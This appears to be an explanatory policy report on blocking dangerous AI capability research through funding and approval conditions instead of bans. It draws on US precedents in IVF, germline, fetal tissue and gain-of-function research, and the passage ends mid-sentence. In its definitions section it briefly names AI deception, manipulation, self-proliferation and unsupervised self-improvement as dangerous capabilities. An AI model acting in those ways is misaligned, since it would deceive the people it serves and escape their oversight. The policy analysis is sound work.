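# Blocking dangerous AI capability research through required review rather than legal prohibition

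## What a review condition is and how it differs from a ban

Governments, universities and research funders often send hazardous or contested research to a committee of experts before it starts. Many of these committees can only advise, and cannot fine anyone, close a laboratory or make an experiment a crime. But if researchers cannot get funding, publish or use the machines they need without the committee's approval, its advice can stop a whole category of research, much as a ban would. There are several examples in biomedical research. Whether this method could also hold back research aimed at dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities is a newer question.

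A review body is a committee that examines proposed research and approves it, makes a recommendation on it, or declines to consider it. A review condition is a rule that researchers must have a review body's approval to get something they need. A review condition becomes a de facto ban when it leaves a category of research with no practical way to proceed in the places it covers, even though no law forbids the work.

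Some rules require only that a body has reviewed a project, whatever it concluded. When the US Department of Health and Human Services repealed one such rule, it described review by an ethics board as having been a "prerequisite" for federal funding of research on human in vitro fertilisation (HHS 1994). Under such a rule, a project is blocked if the review never happens, and no official has to defend the outcome. From 1980 the US government had no such board, so it could not fund the research.

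People often call this kind of arrangement a moratorium, meaning a suspension of research that is presented as temporary, whether or not it ends. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, which Cook-Deegan wrote in 1997 for a US bioethics commission considering human cloning, distinguishes two uses of the word. Sometimes work pauses while somebody analyses the risk. His classic example is from 1974, when molecular biologists voluntarily put off certain gene-splicing experiments until safety guidelines existed. In other cases the word means "a ban I don't want to call a ban", and he thought the suggestion that it was temporary was deliberately disingenuous. One way to distinguish the two is to check whether anyone has the job of ending the suspension. The biologists of 1974 had asked for a committee to write guidelines and for an international meeting on the hazards, and both followed within a year.

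### The four links

A review condition stops research only while four things hold at once. Each of them can fail separately, as the invented examples show.

1. **The rules make approval necessary for a resource.** A university asks its AI researchers to consult an ethics panel but releases their budgets whether or not they do. A team that dislikes the panel's opinion files it and starts work.
2. **The work needs that resource.** A foundation refuses grants for research on automated hacking unless a panel approves the project. The researcher who wants to do it has a salary, a laptop and a model downloaded from the internet, and never applies for a grant.
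3. **No substitute is available.** A national computing centre turns away a training run that its review body has declined to consider. The team rents the same kind of processors from a commercial cloud company the following week.
4. **No higher official overrides the body.** A board recommends against a project to train a model that designs toxins. The minister who controls the budget wants the results for defence purposes and funds it anyway.

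The third link has failed most visibly in the past. Cook-Deegan reports that when federal money for research on in vitro fertilisation stopped, the work moved to private centres funded by clinical fees and donations. Displacement is this movement of restricted research to funders, companies or countries that the condition does not cover. The condition can still matter when research moves, because a substitute that costs more or takes longer to arrange slows the work.

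The fourth link depends on who makes the final decision. The United States Government (2026) policy on high-risk pathogen research, for example, lets agencies fund certain projects only after a review body has made a recommendation, but leaves the decision with the agency. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes two bills from March 2025 that would go further by creating an independent board to review and approve such funding. Officials can also overrule a body to restrict research, as President Clinton did in 1994 when he rejected part of an expert panel's advice on embryo research within hours of its being forwarded. That kind of override keeps a de facto ban in place or creates one, so the chain breaks only when officials allow work that the review body refused.

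### Four arrangements

A condition attached to a resource sits between two stronger arrangements, which rest on statute, and a weaker one, which rests on persuasion.

| Arrangement | Whom it binds | What follows if someone goes ahead without approval | What it takes to reopen the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal prohibition | Everyone in the country | Prosecution | A new statute |
| Statutory licensing | Everyone in the country | Legal penalties for working without a licence | A decision by the licensing authority, within the limits of its statute |
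| Condition attached to a resource | Anyone who wants the resource | Loss of the resource, though the work stays lawful | A decision by the review body or by whoever controls the resource |
| Voluntary advice | Nobody | Criticism from colleagues | Nothing formal |

In the 1990s, three countries blocked research on genetic changes that a patient's children would inherit, each in a different way. Germany made it a crime. British law barred the country's licensing authority from licensing it. In the United States, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) announced that it would "not at present entertain" proposals. The RAC advised the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency and, according to *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), the world's largest funder of basic research. Cook-Deegan preferred the American arrangement because it was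 easy to undo. If a defensible medical use emerged, the RAC could announce a change of policy and review the proposal, whereas Germany's parliament would have had to amend a statute. This flexibility is a weakness for anyone who wants a restriction to last.

The most familiar resource condition is the one behind institutional review boards (IRBs), the local committees that vet research on human subjects at universities and hospitals. An institution that does federally funded research on human subjects signs an agreement with the government to protect them. The rules then cover its researchers even in studies without federal money, but they don't cover researchers at institutions that haven't signed an agreement. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* notes the same limit in US biosafety rules, which apply only to institutions that accept NIH grants.

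Voluntary advice is sometimes followed. Cook-Deegan knew of no breach of the 1974 pause while it remained voluntary, even though laboratories were competing hard. But the pause lasted only about seven months, in a small field whose leading scientists had asked for it. He doubted that scientists would have tolerated more burdensome or less flexible rules for long.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* that most ethical oversight in AI is still advice of this kind. They say that ethics statements, impact assessments and published descriptions of models produce knowledge about risks, but nobody has the authority to act on it. They propose a formal veto that universities, funders and conferences could adopt without new treaties. They define it as a power over the transfer and deployment of research, not over inquiry or publication, and aim it chiefly at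 military use. Some of their suggestions, however, come close to review conditions on research itself. Universities could require review before accepting military grants, or delay publication until someone has assessed the risks, and objections from affected communities could block projects at the funding stage.

Their paper includes a small mathematical model of why advice fails. Suppose responsibility for stopping a harmful use is spread evenly over *n* actors, and each coordinates with the others with probability α. The share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is then αⁿ⁻¹/*n*. With the paper's default values of six actors and α = 0.95, the share is about 0.13.

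A further part of the model deals with competition. Each institution picks a level of restraint *r* between 0 and 1 and receives

β(1 − *r*)*r̄* + γ*r* − κ*r*²,

where *r̄* is the average restraint of its competitors, β the advantage of taking work that others decline, γ the prestige that restraint brings and κ its cost. An institution does best at *r* = (γ − β*r̄*)/2κ, so the more its rivals hold back, the less it pays to join them. If all choose alike, restraint settles at γ/(β + 2κ), which is 0.15 for the default values of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6.

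The numbers are illustrative, since nobody measured the coefficients. The model also assumes its conclusion about vetoes, because it sets the enforceable share to 1 and raises restraint to the level the veto prescribes once a veto exists. It clearly explains how competition wears down voluntary advice, but it provides no evidence that a veto would hold in practice.

### What counts as dangerous AI capability research

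The life sciences already have names for research that may need this kind of control. Dual-use research of concern is legitimate research whose results others could readily misuse to cause serious harm. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, trace the usual definition to a 2004 report by the US National Research Council. They distinguish it from an older sense of "dual use" in export law, which covers goods with both civil and military applications. They also reject the broadest sense, anything people could use for good or ill, because it would include kitchen knives. Their criterion is the potential for large-scale harm. Gain-of-function research, a narrower category, gives a biological agent new or stronger properties, such as the ability to spread more easily or infect new hosts. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function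 research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* lists its stated purposes as predicting how viruses evolve, designing vaccines and preparing countermeasures.

By analogy, dangerous AI capability research is research that is intended or likely to give AI systems abilities that could cause severe harm. The central examples are helping with biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks autonomously, and self-improvement without supervision. *Unmitigated?* (2026), which examines how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, adds deception, manipulation, political strategy and self-proliferation, meaning a system's ability to spread copies of itself. Developers have also written their own definitions. One, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), describes self-improvement as the ability to "accelerate AI research, including to increase the system's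 own capability".

Definitions like these describe what a finished model can do. A review body has to judge a proposal, often before the model exists, so it must ask what the researchers are trying to build and what they are likely to end up with. The definition covers likely outcomes as well as aims because an accidental result can be as dangerous as an intended one.

Much research on dangerous capabilities does not create them. Training a model on laboratory records to make it better at modifying viruses creates a capability. Testing an existing model on a fixed set of virology questions measures one, and building filters to keep such material out of training data defends against one. A condition that blocked all three would leave governments and companies knowing less about the systems already in use. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) draws a similar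 line in discussing what rivals could safely share. It treats some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system could be sensitive.

Safety research and dangerous capability research can be hard to separate in practice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends "malicious fine-tuning" as a safety test. Researchers retrain an openly released model for harmful purposes to find out what an attacker could make of it, and in doing so create the capability they are measuring. Similarly, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that an AI system that finds flaws in software could strengthen both defence and attack, so even a defensive project may produce an offensive tool.

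The researchers' stated purpose is therefore little help in judging a project's risk, and it is more useful to ask what the project will produce. A test score and a description of the weakness leave an attacker with most of the work still to do, while a retrained model or a method that anyone could repeat leaves less.

### Why AI is a hard case

The biomedical committees got much of their power from public money, which the leading AI research companies do not depend on. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) described powerful AI as being developed in the private sector "with very little government oversight". Revenues from frontier models, the most capable ones, rose by over 400% in a year, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, and AI investment in 2026 is on course to exceed the annual output of a country among the world's 30 largest economies. In terms of the four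 links, a company with that kind of backing can ignore a condition on research grants because its work does not need the resource.

Review at the point of publication gives less control in machine learning than in biology. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) describes a field in which researchers openly share findings and often put complete source code online. Nobody has to approve this first. The paper also places release on a scale that runs from an idea through pseudocode and a detailed paper to training data, trained models and finally a ready-made product. Each step lets less skilled people reproduce the result. A review body could in principle allow the paper and hold back the trained model, but even the idea may be enough for a capable reader who had not thought of it.

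Nobody can recall a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, once a developer has released them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* puts openly downloadable models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. If a review condition does not cover the developers of those models, restricting the leading laboratories may delay the spread of a dangerous ability by less than a year.

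The existing controls on pathogen research do not fill the gap either. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that, in most cases, the new US rules do not prohibit purely computational work, even when it designs novel biological agents. The restrictions begin when a proposal includes plans to make the agent in a laboratory, and most of the dangerous AI research never includes such plans.

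## How advisory bodies have blocked research in practice

Since 1980, review conditions have kept whole categories of biomedical research from going ahead with US government support. In one case, the required board no longer existed. In another, a committee refused to consider a category of proposals. In a third, a board reviewed projects one by one and advised against nearly all of them. In the fourth, a government department kept a suspension in place after its own expert panel had recommended funding. All four cases fell under the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) or its agency NIH, and all concerned embryos, fetuses or inherited genes.

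Cases chosen because research stopped show that required review can block work, but not how often it does. The same bodies usually let research proceed. By December 1996 the RAC had considered 149 gene therapy protocols, and Cook-Deegan puts the number approved worldwide at more than two hundred. The Ethics Advisory Board (EAB), whose absence later blocked research on in vitro fertilisation (IVF), approved some studies of fetoscopy, a way of examining a fetus in the womb, even though they carried more than minimal risk. In the mid-1970s, many scientists feared that a national commission's review of fetal research would end valuable work, but the commission recommended conditions under which most of the research continued.

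### The required body does not exist

In 1974, Congress created a commission to recommend rules for research on human subjects. Its members recognised that fixed rules would sometimes stop worthwhile studies, so they also recommended a board, the Ethics Advisory Board (EAB), that could grant exceptions, including for IVF research. Federal regulations then barred the government from funding IVF research unless the EAB had reviewed the project.

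Accounts differ on whether the board had to approve applications. Cook-Deegan says that review was required. Boonstra's *Human Embryo and Fetal Research*, an analysis for the Guttmacher Institute, which supports abortion rights, says that the board had to approve each application. *Lack of Infertility Study Funds Hit*, a December 1989 Los Angeles Times news report, mentions the board's "recommendation". The difference had no practical effect, because the board closed without approving any IVF project.

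In 1979 the EAB found that some IVF research was an acceptable use of federal money and recommended changing the regulations to accommodate it. The head of the department never accepted the recommendation. A year later the EAB's budget went to a new presidential commission on medical ethics, which could write reports on bioethics but did not take over the EAB's job of reviewing individual projects. The regulations still required EAB review, which researchers could no longer get.

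The block lasted 13 years without anyone having to maintain it, but ending it required someone to act publicly on a subject connected with abortion. After a congressional hearing and a critical report on infertility treatment, Otis Bowen, who ran HHS in the late 1980s, planned to charter a new board, but he left office just before signing the charter. Cook-Deegan says that secretaries who declined to act in these disputes usually wanted to spare the president a controversy.

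The *Los Angeles Times* story covers a report in which a House subcommittee accused HHS of breaking its promises to bring the board back. The subcommittee's chairman, Ted Weiss, called the situation a "Catch-22" that officials used as an excuse to refuse funding. Florence Haseltine, who directed an NIH centre for reproductive research, estimated that NIH would receive about 100 IVF-related proposals a year if the research were eligible. This was an informed guess by an official who wanted the funding restored, and only some of the proposals would have won grants. Even so, it suggests that the lack of a board was holding back a whole field, not just a few unusual projects.

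The block also applied beyond IVF, because researchers needed the same board's permission for any fetal study that posed more than minimal risk, unless the study was meant to benefit the fetus. The regulations defined a fetus as existing only from implantation, so a lawyer could have argued that federal money was available for research on a younger embryo created with private funds, but nobody tested this argument.

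Congress cleared the way for funding with the NIH Revitalization Act of 1993, and HHS repealed the review requirement the following year. The subcommittee had already proposed in 1989 that responsibility for IVF research move from the board to the NIH director. NIH accepted proposals in 1994 while a new panel worked out what NIH should fund, but that December President Clinton ruled out federal money for creating embryos for research. From 1995 Congress used spending legislation to bar funding for any research that destroys embryos or knowingly puts them at serious risk. Boonstra wrote in 2001 that this restriction still effectively prohibited federal support for IVF research.

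Congress had also created such a block itself, through a 1985 law that suspended federal funding for certain research on living fetuses and set up a congressional bioethics committee to study the issue. The committee functioned for only eight months and lost its funding in 1989 without issuing a report. The suspension continued until 1993. A suspension that is supposed to end when a committee reports can stay in place just because the committee fails, which helps those who want to keep it.

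### The body declines a whole category

Ordinary gene therapy affects only the patient, but germline gene therapy changes eggs, sperm or early embryos, so the patient's descendants inherit the alteration. In 1984 the RAC set up a working group on human gene therapy, which produced a document of more than a hundred questions for researchers to answer in their proposals. But the committee said that it would "not at present entertain" proposals for germline work.

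The RAC's subcommittee deliberately kept this wording in 1985, when the Council for Responsible Genetics urged an outright ban. Cook-Deegan credits the phrase to James Childress, who later sat on the national bioethics commission. The wording was easy to reverse, and it meant the committee didn't have to judge any particular project. A researcher whose proposal the RAC would not consider therefore had no finding to dispute or list of faults to correct.

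The approval process gave the refusal force. In 1990, when NIH approved its first gene therapy experiment, a proposal had to pass the subcommittee and the full RAC before the NIH director made the final decision. A proposal that the RAC declined to consider would never have reached him through the normal procedure. Institutions had good reason to comply because they could lose NIH funding. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996), a notice about changes to the system, explains that an institution with NIH money for gene-splicing research had to apply the rules to all such research it conducted or sponsored, whoever paid for it. If it did not, NIH could suspend or end all its funding for gene-splicing research at that institution.

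It is hard to say how much research this prevented. There is no equivalent of Haseltine's estimate, and the consensus in the 1980s was that nobody could make inherited changes in humans safely and reliably. Cook-Deegan calls the restrictions of that period "largely academic". This case is weaker evidence than the IVF one because a committee can easily hold back work that no one is ready to do.

In 1995, Donald Rubinstein and colleagues made the first concrete proposal, which the RAC's policy did not cover. They suggested a way for women with diseases of the mitochondria, small structures in the cell that carry a few genes of their own, to have healthy children. Mitochondria pass only from mother to child, through the egg. Doctors would remove the nucleus from a donor's egg, replace it with the nucleus from the patient's egg, and then fertilise the donor's egg. The child would have the parents'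 nuclear genes and the donor's healthy mitochondria. A daughter would pass those mitochondria on to her own children, so this was a germline change by any ordinary definition. But the RAC's rules applied only to research that involved gene splicing, and this method did not, so the RAC could have reviewed the proposal only if the researchers had chosen to submit it.

By then the committee was already losing its power to approve experiments, for reasons that had little to do with the germline. As researchers and officials gained experience with gene therapy, NIH gradually reduced the amount of review:

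- In 1993 it let RAC members review proposals for single patients in writing, between meetings.
- In 1994 it introduced a faster procedure for types of trial that the committee had come to regard as low-risk.
- In 1995 the RAC stopped reviewing proposals that involved no new disease target or delivery method, and left them to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines.
- In July 1996 the NIH director, Harold Varmus, proposed abolishing the RAC and leaving all approval of human gene therapy experiments to the FDA.

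NIH received 71 written comments on the last of these proposals. Of the 61 that discussed abolishing the committee, 41 were against it. On the narrower question of ending its approval power, 23 were in favour and 24 opposed. All 11 industry comments on this question supported the change, while all six from patient and consumer groups opposed it. Some opponents warned that the FDA did not routinely consider moral questions, and that it could ignore the RAC's recommendations once NIH approval was no longer required.

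In November 1996 NIH proposed a compromise that would keep the RAC as a public forum for discussing novel experiments but cut its membership from 25 to 15 and end its approval of individual proposals. NIH argued that this approval duplicated the work of the FDA, which, unlike NIH, had legal authority over the experiments. It also worried that people mistook approval on safety grounds for scientific endorsement of early trials, some of which were badly designed. In 1997 Cook-Deegan described the smaller committee's duties as discussion, advice and the public review of trial data.

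The germline policy was still in the guidelines when he wrote, but the RAC could no longer stop a proposal by refusing to discuss it, because the decision now lay with the FDA. The first of the four links was gone, since the committee's approval was no longer necessary. The policy had relied on an approval process built mainly for other experiments, and it lost its force when officials decided that those experiments no longer needed the process.

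### The body reviews and refuses

In June 2019 the Trump administration stopped government scientists from using fetal tissue obtained from induced abortions. It required proposals from researchers outside government to go to an ethics advisory board before NIH could fund them, according to *NIH Prohibits Use of Federal Funds for Research Involving Human Fetal Tissue* (2026), a summary of the changing rules by the law firm Ropes & Gray. The restriction applied to fresh tissue and cells, products made from them and laboratory animals carrying them, but not to fetal cell lines that already existed.

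The administration took about a year to appoint the board, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *NIH cuts fetal tissue research restrictions* (2021). Until then, no one could carry out the required review, so the rule could only block research, as the old IVF rule had.

The law required between a third and a half of the board's members to be accomplished scientists, and the rest to include at least one lawyer, one ethicist, one physician and one theologian. It let the HHS secretary, Alex Azar, choose the individuals. When the policy was announced, Lawrence Goldstein, a neuroscientist at the University of California, San Diego, said in Scientific American's *Trump Administration Halts Fetal-Tissue Research by Government Scientists* that the extra review might in effect end funding for the field. "It's all a matter of who gets appointed," he said. Azar later appointed Goldstein to the 15-member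 board, where he was the only member who had used fetal tissue in his own work. Most of the others strongly identified with opposition to abortion.

The board met once, on 31 July 2020, mostly in private. It considered 14 proposals, all of which NIH had already judged scientifically worthy, and recommended that the secretary withhold funds from 13. NIH's *Report of the Human Fetal Tissue Research Ethics Advisory Board* (2020) gives the vote on each. Two refusals were unanimous and another four had no more than two votes against, but one passed by only 8 to 7.

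Members assessed whether the researchers had justified using fetal tissue and the amount they wanted, whether they had properly considered alternatives, and whether the women donating the tissue had given valid consent. One proposal named several suppliers but did not include consent documents for all of them, and another did not show that the researchers had searched the literature for alternatives. Every member voted against those two, including those who supported fetal tissue research in general. Other objections would have been difficult for any applicant to answer. One member said that a study was "too interwoven with the practice of abortion", and another asked whether a woman in that situation could ever validly consent to donate tissue. The only proposal that a majority supported, by 9 votes to 6, would have used tissue already in storage to develop a model that might make fetal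 tissue unnecessary in later research.

Several of the rejected projects also aimed to replace fetal tissue. NIH had invited scientists to develop new kinds of mice with human immune systems and required them to compare these with existing mice made using fetal tissue. Members could vote only for or against withholding funds, although some said they would support particular projects with the fetal tissue part removed. Two members wrote a dissent arguing that the membership had been "clearly an attempt to block funding of as many contracts and grants as possible". They predicted that the result would not reduce the use of fetal tissue.

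Although the board was advisory, its advice could limit the secretary's decision. Under section 492A of the Public Health Service Act, he could refuse to fund a project on ethical grounds only if a majority of the board recommended refusal, or if he found the board's advice to fund it "arbitrary and capricious". If the board advised against funding, he could still fund the project. The law therefore protected researchers from a secretary acting alone, but offered little protection if he appointed a board that agreed with him.

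Azar could let the advice take effect without announcing a decision. According to BuzzFeed News' *Trump’s Fetal Tissue Ethics Board Just Voted To Block Most Research*, the projects would in effect have lost their funding if he had done nothing by November, when the funding cycle ended. The policy led to the denial of most outside funding requests, according to HealthDay's *NIH Ends Funding for Research Using Human Fetal Tissue* (2026). In April 2021, Goldstein said the board had killed "great research projects".

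The block ended three months after President Biden took office, when NIH dropped the review requirement and said it would not convene another such board. NIH kept the rule that applicants must explain at length why they needed fetal tissue. Speaking just after the change, Goldstein said he hoped the policy would not become a "yo-yo" that changed with each administration.

The policy changed again on 22 January 2026, when NIH (2026) announced that it would no longer fund any research using tissue from elective abortions. This time officials did not use a review board. NIH gave mostly scientific and financial reasons, such as better alternatives and limited resources, but also mentioned ethical concerns. That emphasis may matter, because section 492A restricts refusals made on ethical grounds. NIH had supported only 77 projects using fetal tissue in the 2024 financial year, after a decline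 that began in 2019. The decline continued after the board had gone, so the review condition cannot be its only cause. Better alternatives, the longer applications and researchers' fear of another reversal could all have contributed.

### Officials ignore favourable advice

In the late 1980s, scientists were beginning to transplant fetal tissue into the brains of adults with Parkinson's disease. When NIH asked for permission to fund such research, Robert Windom, the assistant secretary for health, suspended funding in March 1988. He sent ten questions to a specially appointed panel and said the suspension would last until NIH had the panel's report. The most contentious questions were about the connection between the research and abortion.

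The suspension looked like a moratorium meant to allow time for analysis. The panel answered the questions and recommended that the government fund the research, and a standing committee that advised the NIH director accepted the recommendations. The HHS secretary then rejected the use of tissue from elective abortions, and in 1989 the department extended the suspension indefinitely. The panel's report should have ended the suspension, but it didn't because the department had never promised to follow the advice.

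The suspension lasted nearly five years, until President Clinton lifted it by executive order in January 1993, within days of taking office. Later that year Congress put the funding of transplantation research into law, with conditions that included informed consent and a ban on selling the tissue. Ropes & Gray say the suspension covered all research using tissue from induced abortions, while Boonstra says it covered only transplantation research, which fits Windom's reason for imposing it.

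The panel itself did not block anything, but its appointment helped officials defend the suspension at the start, since they could say they were waiting for expert advice. The IVF case began similarly. The EAB had also advised in favour of the research before it closed, and the department had not acted on the advice.

Section 492A would now make this harder to repeat, because it gives an ethics board's advice a protection that the 1988 panel lacked. If a board set up under that law recommends funding a project, the secretary can refuse on ethical grounds only after finding the advice arbitrary and capricious.

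### Comparing the four routes

| Case | What the body did | Who could have lifted the block | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IVF research | Found the research acceptable, then closed | HHS secretary, by appointing a new board, or Congress | 1980 to 1993 | Act of Congress |
| Germline gene therapy | Declined to consider any proposal | The RAC, by changing its policy | From about 1985 | Still in place in 1997, but weakened by the plan to end RAC approval |
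| Fetal tissue research, 2019 rule | Advised against 13 of 14 projects | HHS secretary | June 2019 to April 2021 | Reversal under a new president |
| Fetal tissue transplantation | Recommended funding | HHS secretary | March 1988 to January 1993 | Executive order by a new president |

Of these bodies, only the RAC and the 2020 board opposed the research. The EAB and the 1988 panel advised in favour, and the research stopped anyway. In these cases, a rule withheld money or approval by default, and senior officials were content to leave it in place. Some officials set out to stop the research, as the secretary did when he rejected the 1988 panel's advice. The IVF block seems to have started more by accident. The government closed the EAB to pay for another commission, and Cook-Deegan does not suggest that anyone did so to stop IVF research. The block became deliberate over the following decade,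 as successive secretaries left the board's seats empty.

A determined superior could have ended any of these blocks. A secretary could have appointed a new EAB at any time in the 1980s, and Azar could have funded all 14 projects. This made the blocks vulnerable to elections. Three of the four ended in the first year of a new presidency, two in 1993 and one in 2021. The RAC's policy, which came from a committee of experts rather than political appointees, outlasted several changes of administration, but it faced little pressure because hardly anyone was ready to do the work.

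Researchers needed approval in every case until NIH moved to end the RAC's role. University scientists who depended on NIH grants had few good alternatives, but IVF research could move to private clinics, so requiring approval for NIH grants slowed that research without stopping it. The RAC's rules were harder to avoid because they also covered an institution's privately funded experiments.

Most of these disputes were about the moral status of embryos and fetuses, which no experiment could settle, and both sides of the abortion debate were well organised. Cook-Deegan contrasts them with the early controversy over gene splicing, where the feared harm was physical. Researchers could test whether altered bacteria were dangerous, and reviewers relaxed the rules as the evidence came in. A condition on dangerous AI capability research would be more like the gene-splicing rules, because people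 can measure at least some of a model's capabilities. Its supporters would then need to show that the danger was real, and to keep showing it as the evidence changed.

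## Making approval a condition of funding

A funder that requires approval before it pays must decide how severely to penalize work done without approval. The researcher could lose the grant for that project, the institution could lose its grants, or either could lose the right to apply again. US agencies have used all three penalties, and their most recent policy on pathogen research combines them.

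### How far a condition reaches

The simplest condition applies to a single grant. The agency will not fund a certain kind of project until someone has reviewed it, but the condition does not cover other work in the same building. The 2019 fetal tissue rule worked this way for outside researchers. A scientist with private money could run the same experiment in the same laboratory without this review, and the agency might never hear about it.

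NIH makes its rules on gene-splicing research a condition of its awards, and they apply across each institution it supports. A draft that NIH (2026) published in August would keep this arrangement but cover far more research, including work with genetically modified organisms, toxins, prions and naturally occurring agents that cause human disease. A senior official at each institution would sign a four-year assurance of compliance, which NIH would have to approve. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the agency also wants to bring its biosafety committees closer to the committees that review research on people and animals.

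A funder can have some influence over people with no current grant if they expect to need its money later, because it can bar them from receiving it. In May 2026, HHS proposed barring Ralph Baric, a coronavirus researcher at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, from federal funds. Scientific American reported that the department accused him of "deceptive" communications with officials at NIH's infectious disease institute. The threat of such a bar has little effect on a company that has never applied for federal money.

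| What the funder can withhold | What research the condition covers | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| The grant for one project | That project | The researcher can use other money |
| The institution's grants | All research of that kind at the institution, whoever pays | The penalty also hurts scientists who did nothing wrong, so officials hesitate to use it |
| The right to apply in future | Whatever research the funder names, including work it does not pay for | It has no force over people who do not expect to apply |

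### The Cline case

Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), broke an institution-wide condition in 1980. He wanted to treat beta-thalassaemia, an inherited disease in which the body makes too little haemoglobin. He planned to remove some of a patient's bone marrow, add working genes to the cells and put them back. He applied to UCLA's human subjects committee in 1979. In July 1980, while the committee was still considering the proposal, he treated one patient in Jerusalem and another in Naples. The committee rejected the proposal later that month.

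Neither patient benefited. Cline had also used gene-spliced DNA without the approval that NIH rules required from UCLA's biosafety committee. The treatments took place in foreign hospitals, but the rules still applied to him because he worked at UCLA and held NIH grants. The story reached the press that October, and in 1981 NIH concluded that he had violated its requirements on both human subjects and gene splicing. Cline resigned as head of his division and lost some of his federal grants. For three years, reviewers of his new applications received the findings against him.

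The review did not prevent either treatment. The penalties came afterwards, so they could only discourage other researchers from doing the same. NIH punished Cline but not UCLA, although its rules allowed it to withdraw an institution's funding. Taking away a whole university's grants would have stopped the work of many people who had nothing to do with the case. The threat of losing them is probably useful mainly because it gives a university a strong reason to supervise its staff.

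### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function research that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible between them by the respiratory route. It also asked scientists who already had money for such work, from any source, to stop voluntarily. The head of a funding agency could exempt research that was urgently needed for public health or national security.

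When the pause ended in December 2017, NIH director Francis Collins said it had halted 21 projects. NIH had let ten of them resume through exemptions, five on influenza and five on MERS, before the government settled its permanent rules.

These figures leave out projects that officials decided were not gain-of-function research. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes an informal group of NIH scientists who advised on which proposals fell under the pause. The group let experiments with hybrid coronaviruses at a laboratory in Wuhan go ahead because the work did not meet the agency's definition. Some of those viruses later proved more infectious and more harmful in mice carrying human genes. U.S. Right to Know is an advocacy group that campaigns against this kind of research, and a surprising result would not prove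 that the NIH group had misapplied the definition. But the people who classified the proposals had as much power over which ones went ahead as the people who reviewed them later.

HHS replaced the pause with a review framework for research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. These are pathogens that could spread widely and cause serious disease, and that someone has made more transmissible or more harmful. NIH would identify such proposals and send them to a group of officials from across the department, who would advise on whether to fund them and under what conditions. NIH would then decide.

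The group reviewed only three projects in its first five years. It cleared at least two, both on influenza, at laboratories in Wisconsin and the Netherlands, and no outright refusal became public. GAO found in January 2023 that the framework did not explain what "reasonably anticipated" meant in its definition, so funding agencies had no clear standard for deciding which proposals to refer. The group may have reviewed so few projects because very few scientists proposed such work, or because agencies referred very little of it.

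For the projects on record, the restrictions mostly caused delay. The influenza research that had started the controversy eventually received approval. But delay can end a project. The pause lasted 38 months, and an NIH research grant usually runs for no more than five years, so a project that waited the whole time could have lost most of its funded life, and its staff would have had to find other work. Nobody counted the scientists who changed subject or never applied, so it is impossible to say how much research the pause and the framework prevented altogether.

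### Suspending the work before setting up the review

A stricter policy was about to replace the framework when President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025. The order stopped federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" such as China. It also suspended such research elsewhere until the White House science office wrote a new policy, due within 120 days. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that it was unclear whether the older policies still governed the research that the stricter policy would have covered in the meantime.

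Two days after the order, NIH announced that it would not consider new awards for research that met the definition, according to Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine. On 18 June it issued its *Implementation Update* (2025), which dealt with existing projects. The University of Maine told its researchers that NIH would end support for such projects in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend support for the rest. This included collaborations that involved no transfer of NIH money. Grant holders had until 30 June to check their own research.

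The suspension affected dozens of grants, according to a letter organised by the American Society for Microbiology (ASM). Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for better treatment of HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 suspended awards for tuberculosis research. It objected that "gain-of-function" normally refers to research that explicitly aims to make a microbe better at causing disease.

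Ordinary tuberculosis research can easily fit a broader definition. To learn how the bacterium becomes resistant to a drug, scientists often grow it in the presence of that drug and study the mutants that survive. This produces a resistant strain, but resistance already arises in patients, and the purpose is to find better treatments. A rule that covers any increase in drug resistance will include this work unless coverage also depends on how much danger the new strain adds to what already exists.

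ASM argued that the suspended research was already subject to close review, and that NIH had ignored the people and procedures responsible for that review. ASM had an interest in the outcome because its members depend on these grants, but it identified a practical problem. The new review body did not exist yet, so a scientist who thought that officials had flagged a harmless project could not ask it for a decision.

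The new policy was due on 2 September 2025 but did not appear until 20 July 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said the projects would still be suspended until the agencies had published their guidance and set up the review body. NIH could then process them under the new rules, but they might still be refused.

The review body was due by 18 October 2026 and the guidance by 17 November, although another passage in the policy gives agencies until mid-January 2027 for the guidance. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the research as paused. The law firm Jones Day (2026) described the policy in a newsletter dated 17 November but did not report that either the body or the guidance was in place. By early December, 19 months into the suspension, there was no public sign of either, though officials may have appointed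 the body without announcing it.

### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

The United States Government policy covers two broad categories of research, dangerous gain-of-function research and international research of concern. The international rules bar federal money for work involving listed foreign countries, institutions or people, and require a risk assessment before agencies fund other risky work in countries with inadequate oversight. For gain-of-function research, the rules depend on how likely a dangerous result is. Federal agencies may not fund dangerous gain-of-function research at all. They may fund "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, but only after the new body has reviewed it. Both definitions refer to the same seven outcomes:

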